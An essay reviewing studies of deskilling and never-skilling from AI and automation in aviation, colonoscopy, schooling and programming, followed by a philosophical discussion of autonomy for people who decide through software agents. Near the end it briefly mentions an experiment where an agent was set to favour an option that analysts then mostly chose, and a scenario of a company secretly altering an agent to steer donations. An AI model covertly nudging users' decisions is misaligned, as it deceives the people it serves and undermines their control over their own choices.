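In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots kept the physical skills of scanning the instruments and handling the controls, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the plane's position.

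In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues examined whether airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers, lose their manual flying skills. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) switched off. During simulated arrivals without these aids, the pilots strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from their assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from course and strayed from altitude once. These differences could be due to chance.

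The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and directs it to each new stage of the route. None of them practised navigating without it. All but one could still tune the older radio beacons, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

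Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some of the instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots said that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave a false reading, five of the 16 did not check the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, as happened on Air France Flight 447, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning sounded. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

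The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how well they had navigated earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had received considerable training in navigation, so lost skill is a reasonable explanation for their errors, but so is inattention. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing. But mind-wandering during the test could also cause errors in pilots who had not lost any skill.

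The difference between the two kinds of skill matters for decision-making because agents mostly take over the cognitive kind. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of where the plane is and where it should be is "flat-out intellectual work". Someone supervising a software agent similarly has to keep track of a plan, anticipate the next step and notice when information conflicts. Physical fluency can also hide the loss of cognitive skill, since a passenger or examiner watching these pilots steer would have had little reason to suspect that they could not navigate.

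### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

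Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the AI.

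The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They carried out 1,443 examinations without AI:

| Period | Examinations without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 points.

 

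Detection fell at all four centres, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

### Other explanations for the fall

Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI or go without it, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for differences between the groups.

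The results with AI also suggest that the patients may have changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate with AI should have been about 34% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without AI, but so would doctors who searched less carefully in every examination.

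The busier schedule may have mattered too. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Chance could also explain part of the fall, because detection rates that were unusually high before AI were likely to drop somewhat anyway. The centre with the highest rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall.

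Even if AI caused the decline, it probably didn't do so by depriving the doctors of practice. They still performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change over a few months for unrelated reasons, but their experience also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. In the terms used above, this would be an altered habit.

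Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may spend more effort exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. This is possible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń and two of his colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies must determine "whether this effect is genuine".

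### Studies that found no decline

A later Norwegian trial came closer to a proper test of what happens when AI is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them improved between the first and last periods, and three got worse.

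The trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Its margin of error allows for a fall to roughly 23% among the experienced doctors. It also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. It had no control group to show how the doctors would have changed without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and may have gone back to searching for adenomas unaided. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on this explanation. It followed doctors at a single centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. These doctors also alternated between working with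 and without AI, yet their detection rate without it did not decline, and those who were good at finding adenomas at the start improved.

The Japanese study was not randomised either, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also states that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

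In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) raise a different concern, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, were also more common without AI.

The difference looks smaller in the counts from the Japanese team's response, *Reply to Henry and East*. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, and AI finds many more small ones, which lowers the share that are dangerous. In groups of 2,356 patients each, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. They also found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. The team argues that these cancers, about 2 cm across on average,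 were too large for AI to make much difference, so the patients in the two groups probably differed. Either way, the dispute is about what doctors miss while using AI, not whether they lose skill.

### Gains while the aid is in use

Any loss of unaided skill has to be weighed against what doctors gain from using AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration. At 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 facilities without the devices, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The devices therefore appear to have raised detection by about five percentage points, and doctors at all levels of experience benefited.

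This is much stronger evidence of benefit than the Polish study is of harm. But this study did not take the devices away again, so it cannot show how the doctors would perform without them. An accompanying editorial warned that the devices could hide trainees' lack of skill until the devices were removed.

### Evidence from other professions

Few studies outside colonoscopy have tested how skilled people perform once AI assistance is removed. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* treats the extent of deskilling in radiology as an open question, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among ultrasound sonographers.

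Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a study of accountants who lost an automated accounting system after using it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to true deskilling than the Polish result is, because the accountants had gone years without practice. The system did not use AI, but people can forget a task whatever kind of machine does it for them.

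The same article presents an experiment with 52 software engineers as evidence that AI erodes skill. The engineers who used AI scored lower on a quiz about a task they had just completed, so the experiment measured what they had learned, not whether they had lost existing skills. To test for deskilling, a software company could measure how well experienced programmers find faults without an agent, test them again after a year, and compare those who used agents heavily with those who used them less.

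Few AI researchers seem to be working on the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant work, and this one did not cover medical or psychological journals. Still, most professions lack evidence mainly because few people have looked for it, so its absence tells us little about whether people are keeping their skills.

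### Skills that nobody needs any more

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. Navigators once found their position at sea by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon and working through tables. A GPS receiver gives a position faster and more accurately, and works under cloud. Most sailors today never learned celestial navigation and spent the time on something more useful.

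Similarly, the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. His example supports the objection, but it also shows that a skill can remain necessary for years after people stop learning it, because patients whose operations went wrong in the meantime still needed a surgeon who could perform open surgery.

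Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill becomes unsafe if institutions do not preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the 1990s but resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy can jam GPS. A weekend sailor within sight of land needs celestial navigation less, because a chart and a compass are enough.

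Misleading automation is a harder problem because people need some skill to notice it, though they may not need all of the old skill. A navigator can discover that a GPS position is wrong by comparing the charted depth with the depth under the ship, without using a sextant. Similarly, it would probably be safe for airline pilots to forget how to tune radio beacons, but not how to keep track of their position or cross-check an altimeter.

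The objection is also weak for colonoscopy, even in a clinic that never switches the AI off. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose the whole bowel wall. In the Veterans Health Administration study, the devices did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Doctors who looked only at what the AI marked would miss some of these lesions.

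People who use a software agent to make decisions often risk losing the skill they would need to judge its work. A manager can safely forget how to format reports once an agent does it for her. But if she forgets how to judge whether a budget is sound, she can no longer check the agent's budgets, and she may not realise that she has lost the ability.

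## Learning a skill with an agent at hand

A manager who learned to judge budgets before she had an agent might lose that ability (deskilling). Her successor, who has had an agent since her first day in the job, may never acquire it (never-skilling). The successor may also learn the agent's mistakes (mis-skilling). If the agent always leaves maintenance costs out of its budgets, for example, she may come to leave them out of her own.

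Experienced people can fail to acquire skills too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even a senior doctor is a novice at recognising a disease she has never seen. If an AI system names the disease before she has compared the possibilities, she may not learn to tell it from similar ones. People may ask for the most help with unfamiliar cases, which would also teach them the most, though this still needs testing.

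A low score on a test taken without the agent cannot show whether someone has lost a skill or never had it. Retraining them might show which, because people often relearn forgotten material faster than others learn it from scratch.

### Why correct answers can teach little

Psychologists distinguish performance (how well someone does during practice) from learning (what they can still do after a delay and in new conditions). Fan notes that the two can move in opposite directions. Practice that feels harder because people have to recall things and notice and correct their errors often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. Psychologists call these demands desirable difficulties.

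Suppose two trainees each handle ten loan applications. One gets four wrong and works out why. The other copies ten correct decisions from an agent. The copied work looks better, but the trainee who made mistakes has had more practice in the skills needed to decide without help.

Not every difficulty is useful, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to change had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as students who were only prompted to reflect. Beginners may not know how to act on a prompt to reflect.

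### Mathematics practice in a Turkish school

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two chatbots built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an open chatbot, with a guided tutor that gave hints, or with only their books and notes.

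| Practice condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. That 17% drop was 5.4 points out of 100, and the percentage looks large partly because the exam was hard. Pupils with the guided tutor did far better in practice than anyone else, but no better on the exam than pupils without AI.

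The chatbot was often wrong, so it could have harmed pupils by teaching them bad methods. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so they could check whether pupils did worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. They found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, the most common kind. The pupils' most frequent message asked for the answer, so the pupils had probably copied without learning much, which is never-skilling rather than mis-skilling. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but copying its answers would probably teach pupils just as little.

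Teachers had also supplied the guided tutor with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, so its help was more accurate as well as less direct. The trial therefore does not show that hints alone protected the pupils who used it.

Pupils were poor judges of what they had learned. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than other pupils, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not.

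### Programmers learning something new

Adults with some experience can also learn less when AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the experiment that Scientific American presented as evidence of eroding skill. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote code using a programming library that none of them knew, and then took a quiz on it. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though it is usually reported as 17%.

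The engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster on average, so most of them gained little time in exchange for the lost learning. Those without it ran into more errors specific to the new library, and The Decoder reports that these errors apparently helped them understand its main concepts. The idea of desirable difficulties would predict this.

Another experiment tested whether people who learn with AI also forget faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave students three programming tasks and either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and kept the results of 55 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the search group 69%. But on questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the students with ChatGPT had learned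 less but did not forget measurably faster.

Differences like this can last longer. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 students studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

AI might also make people less willing to persist with a problem. Liu and colleagues tested this in three experiments and measured how well people worked after losing access to AI. In the two experiments on fractions, participants practised with or without a GPT-5-based assistant that already had each problem and its solution. They were then given three more problems to solve without it. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

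In the first experiment, participants who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had not used it solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, these figures exclude anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This rule excluded people who could not do fractions if they worked alone, but those in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 in the comparison group.

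This difference could in theory account for the whole result. Suppose a quarter of the people in each group could not do fractions and would solve none of the final problems, while the rest would solve 74%. If the comparison group lost the people who could not do fractions and the AI group kept them, the comparison group would average 74% and the AI group about 56%, even if using AI had no effect on anyone. Assuming that they would solve none is extreme, but the example shows how little the first experiment can establish alone.

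In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone a short test before introducing the assistant, and excluded people for lack of skill only if they failed it. The proportions excluded were then similar: 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from their screens.

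| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the selection problem fixed, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, though chance would still not easily explain it. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, also tested people beforehand, and those who had used AI solved fewer questions and skipped more. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI lowers unaided performance straight after use, but mixed evidence that it makes people give up. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone hours or days later, so the effect may have been brief.

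### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All the students then took a proctored test without AI, and returned about a week later to take another test and write a new essay, again without AI.

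On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That gain of 0.28 standard deviations would put an average student ahead of about 61% of the group without AI. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, but this result is less certain because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 7% of the time. Graders also rated the essays the AI group wrote without AI somewhat higher, with similar uncertainty.

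Part of the immediate gain may reflect cheating. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. But neither the proctors nor the students reported any rule-breaking on the test a week later, so cheating does not explain the later result.

Both groups studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and they enjoyed the work slightly more. Like the Turkish pupils, students without AI misjudged AI's effect. They guessed that it would have raised their second-session scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain.

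Other studies support this result. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 that gave AI to randomly chosen learners and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot. Published results may also be too favourable. Fan cites a review of mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

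Some of the largest gains come from AI that comments on a learner's own attempt. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) that Fan describes, 968 people practised communicating with empathy. They did all the communicating themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

### Learning from machines at work and in games

Workers can pick up good habits from a machine's suggestions. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) study of 5,172 customer-support workers. Their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats, and workers who had it resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, and they began to communicate more like the company's best performers.

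The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how workers performed without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. As Tsipursky points out, the study covered one kind of work at one firm, and outages provide weaker evidence than a long randomised test would. The result still counts against the view that accepting a machine's suggestions always prevents learning.

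People with more experience may be better able to learn this way. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI teaching some junior lawyers while doing the work for others.

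Board games provide evidence over longer periods. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. In Go, programs overtook the best human players in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that professionals chose better moves afterwards and tried more new ones. The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the change, but professionals could study the programs' moves and had an obvious reason to.

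Yao argues that chess players benefit from training with a computer because it replaces their opponent, not their own thinking, and because tournaments forbid its use. A player who let the computer choose every move in training would lose in tournaments. Someone who uses an agent at work may never be tested without it.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

Much of the difference between these results may come from what people asked the AI to do. In several experiments, people who had used AI for explanations or hints did better when working without it than people who had used it to produce answers. The table's figures for Shen and Tamkin's engineers come from InfoQ (2026).

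| Study | Comparison | Who decided how people used AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Guided tutor or open chatbot | Researchers, at random | 5 points higher out of 100 with the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Hints or answers | Participants | 76% solved, compared with 65% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Conceptual questions or delegated coding | Participants | 65% or more, compared with below 40% |
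| Contractor and Reyes, after a week | Explanations or finished text | Participants | 0.24 standard deviations above students without AI, compared with 0.24 below |

When participants choose how to use AI, those who ask for explanations may be keen learners who would have learned more anyway. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 12% of the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Neither group had help from AI, so those who did not use the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The test beforehand did not show this difference, but it had only three easy questions.

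Another problem is that only six or seven students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 9% of the AI users, had relied on AI purely to do the work for them. Their low scores a week later could easily be due to chance.

Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using AI provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish trial. In four, steering learners away from finished answers raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a tutor designed to support learning did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on using AI well made students paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. The design of an AI tool can therefore affect how much people learn, but getting them to stop asking for answers does not guarantee they will learn more.

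How much people work alone before asking for help may matter more than how often they ask. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles and let some of them exchange points from their score for correct hints. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more, while the number of hints they used made no clear difference. The participants chose how long to work alone, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others. But the researchers randomly set how many points a hint required, and people who could get hints for few points were later slower without them, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had hints. Their accuracy was about the same.

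### Whether the machine replaced practice

The experiments also differ in which part of the work AI took over. The Turkish pupils and the people doing fractions practised solving problems and were then tested on it, so anyone who copied answers missed the practice they needed for the test. The Middlebury students who used AI mostly asked it to explain the topic, and only a minority had it draft text. Their multiple-choice tests measured their knowledge of the topic, and they could use any writing time that AI saved to read about it. This explanation fits the test results well but the essays less well, because the students' later unaided essays were, if anything, better too.

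Those students also had a fixed amount of time and little else to do with it. Outside the laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the pupils who finished their homework fastest with AI accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got the same scores. The pupils chose how quickly to work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

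Fan describes a similar pattern in 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them. Their results improved without supervision and declined in supervised tests. Other things changed in the same period, but it is hard to see why most of them would have raised unsupervised results while lowering supervised ones.

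Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, those with stronger traces improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6% less than the average. Among those who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI, he found no clear link. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who replace practice with it. This is plausible, but strong programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt without AI.

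The length of the studies explains the conflict less well. The Middlebury students gained within 35 minutes, while Barcaui's students still showed a loss after 45 days. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combined many studies, found no significant difference between short and long ones. The clearest harms do come from single sessions or a few classes, and the chess players trained for years, which might suggest that people learn to use machines better over time. But few of the experiments followed the same learners for more than a few months, so they cannot show what happens to someone who trains for an entire profession with AI.

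### From fractions to decisions

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that results from the classroom may not carry over to medicine, where doctors learn as a by-product of treating patients and nobody arranges the cases to teach them. A fraction problem has one right answer, and a learner can find out at once whether they got it, whereas a manager deciding whether to open a new office has to frame the question, weigh conflicting considerations, and perhaps wait two years to see whether the choice was good.

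Slow feedback could make the effect of AI on judgement either smaller or larger. People who rarely learn whether they were right gain less from practising alone, so they have less to lose by handing the work over. They may even learn more from a machine's good explanation than from their own experience. But they are also less likely to discover that they have learned the machine's mistakes. A call-centre worker who adopts a bad phrase may notice the customer's annoyance within seconds, while a trainee manager who learns to leave out maintenance costs may not discover the mistake until repairs are needed.

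The most relevant evidence concerns skills that people need to check a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who had used AI were weaker at debugging, or finding out why code fails, among other skills. Someone supervising a coding agent needs to be able to debug, and a beginner who never learns how would have to take the agent's explanations on trust. The patent lawyers are also relevant because drafting a patent involves professional judgement, and AI helped those who already had the most of it.

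Most of these learners used a chatbot or an assistant that made suggestions, so they still had to ask for help and decide what to do with it. A software agent can leave its user with less to do. Bastani's pupils at least had to write down the answers they copied, whereas someone who asks an agent to prepare a budget may see only the finished version. This is some reason to expect more never-skilling with agents than with chatbots, although people could use the time saved to study more budgets than they could have prepared themselves.

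A firm that trains accountants could test how agents affect learning by randomly giving half of its new recruits an agent that drafts budgets and the other half one that only comments on drafts they have written. After a year, both groups would judge unfamiliar budgets without help, including some with plausible omissions. Testing only whether they could prepare a correct budget would not be enough, because a future manager will mostly need to recognise an unsound one.

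## Whether a person who decides through an agent still decides for themselves

A manager may let an agent set a budget and still be able to judge budgets as well as ever, but it is less clear that the budget is her own decision. This is a question about autonomy, the capacity to decide by one's own values and reasons, so the answer depends on what makes a value or reason someone's own.

### What makes a decision one's own

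The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), which John Christman revised in 2025, divides the usual conditions for autonomy into two groups. People must be competent, which roughly means that they can reason, control themselves and avoid systematic self-deception. The desires and values they act on must also be authentic, or in some sense their own.

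Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of authenticity in 1971, based on the observation that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. If he smokes anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects, whereas a smoker who is content with his habit acts on a desire he endorses. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted the idea as a model of autonomy.

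Gerald Dworkin built on the same idea in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), where he argued that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and have come to do so in an acceptable way. Someone who approves of a desire only because a hypnotist told him to would presumably fail that test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement of identification and instead required the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

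The main difficulty for endorsement accounts is that manipulation can affect what people endorse as easily as what they want. Checking each endorsement against a higher one doesn't solve this, because the higher one can be manipulated too. Some philosophers therefore emphasize competence more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts on which people govern themselves if they can respond to the reasons they actually have, and others on which they need only be able to examine their motives in light of their beliefs and change them accordingly. Even a badly misinformed person can meet the second standard.

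Relational accounts grew largely out of feminist criticism of both approaches. A woman brought up to believe that husbands should have the final say may endorse that belief on reflection and reason well, yet some philosophers deny that she is autonomous. Others argue that people need enough trust in their own judgement to act on it, and that this trust depends on how others treat them. Christman replies that runaway slaves trusted their own judgement even when nearly everyone around them denied that they had any standing. He adds that a brash teenager may trust his own judgement too much.

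These accounts lead to different questions about someone who lets an agent manage her savings.

| Account | What matters |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | Whether she approves, on reflection, of deciding this way and of the aims the agent pursues |
| Competence | Whether she can understand the options and change her mind for good reasons |
| Relational | Whether she has the confidence and standing to challenge the agent and the company behind it |

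A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one part of life, as some smokers do. Christman also argues that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. So when people use agents, the question is usually whether a particular decision or area of life is still theirs, and seldom whether they have stopped being autonomous altogether.

### The argument from replaced reasoning

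The simplest argument against heavy reliance has two premises and a conclusion:

- People are autonomous only to the extent that their decisions come from their own values and reasoning.
- People who rely heavily on an agent replace their own reasoning with the agent's.
- Heavy reliance on an agent therefore makes people less autonomous.

The answer depends largely on what it takes for a decision to come from one's own reasoning. If autonomy required people to reason through every choice themselves, almost nobody would be autonomous. Patients take the doses their doctors prescribe without working out the pharmacology, and few people who buy a house have read the relevant law.

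A much weaker requirement would be that people decide for themselves whom to follow. *Personal Autonomy* notes that anyone who acts has to treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should take someone else's advice. By this standard, a person who hands everything to an agent is still autonomous because she chose to do so, but so is someone who joined a cult. The encyclopedia entry compares such a person to a political leader who holds office without real power.

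A more plausible requirement, between these, is that a person's values guide how her decisions turn out and that she can notice and correct results that go against them. The manager meets this requirement if she sets the priorities for the budget, looks at the result and would send it back if it cut something she cares about, but not if she also takes her priorities from the agent and would accept any others just as readily. She might use the agent equally often in both cases, so how much a person relies on an agent is a poor guide to how much autonomy she has lost.

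The claim that reliance replaces reasoning is also often false. Someone who hands an agent the search for a flat may spend the time she saves thinking about where she wants to live. And an agent can influence a decision without replacing anyone's reasoning. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment reasoned about their work, yet they usually chose the option that the researchers had assigned the agent to favour. They may have been learning from the agent, if it gave them good reasons. But if it merely made one option easier to pick, they had less control over the decision than they thought. The argument from replaced reasoning does not cover this danger, because it concerns only people who have stopped thinking.

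### A loyal adviser, an altered one and a withdrawn one

Three thought experiments help separate the factors that might matter. In each, a retired teacher gives £5,000 a year to charity and lets an agent choose the recipients.

Suppose a donor lets a perfectly loyal agent choose which causes to fund, and she would endorse every one of its choices if she thought it over. She no longer weighs hunger against literacy herself, but her money goes exactly where it should according to her own values. An endorsement account of autonomy seems to imply that she has lost nothing.

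But agreeing with the result isn't enough to make the decision hers. If a thief with her bank password happened to send the money to the same charities, she would agree with his choices too, but she would not have made them. The agent differs from the thief because she authorised it and can stop it. As long as that remains true, it is hard to see how the loyal agent reduces her autonomy any more than a trusted friend who knows charities well would.

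The harder problem is that there may be no fact about what she would endorse. People often discover what they care about by having to choose. If she has never had to weigh hunger against literacy, she may have no settled view, and might approve of either choice if the agent explained it well. Her approval would then come partly from the agent's explanation. This worry is weaker for a woman of 70 who has given to the same causes all her life than for a student who has used an agent since his first pay packet.

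Now suppose the company secretly changes the agent to favour charities that pay for new donors. The change does not alter the teacher's desires, her ability to reason or her approval of the arrangement. If autonomy depended only on her present state of mind, she would be as autonomous as before, which is hard to believe. Dworkin's condition on how people come to identify with an influence fits this case better, since she approves of the arrangement only because the company has deceived her.

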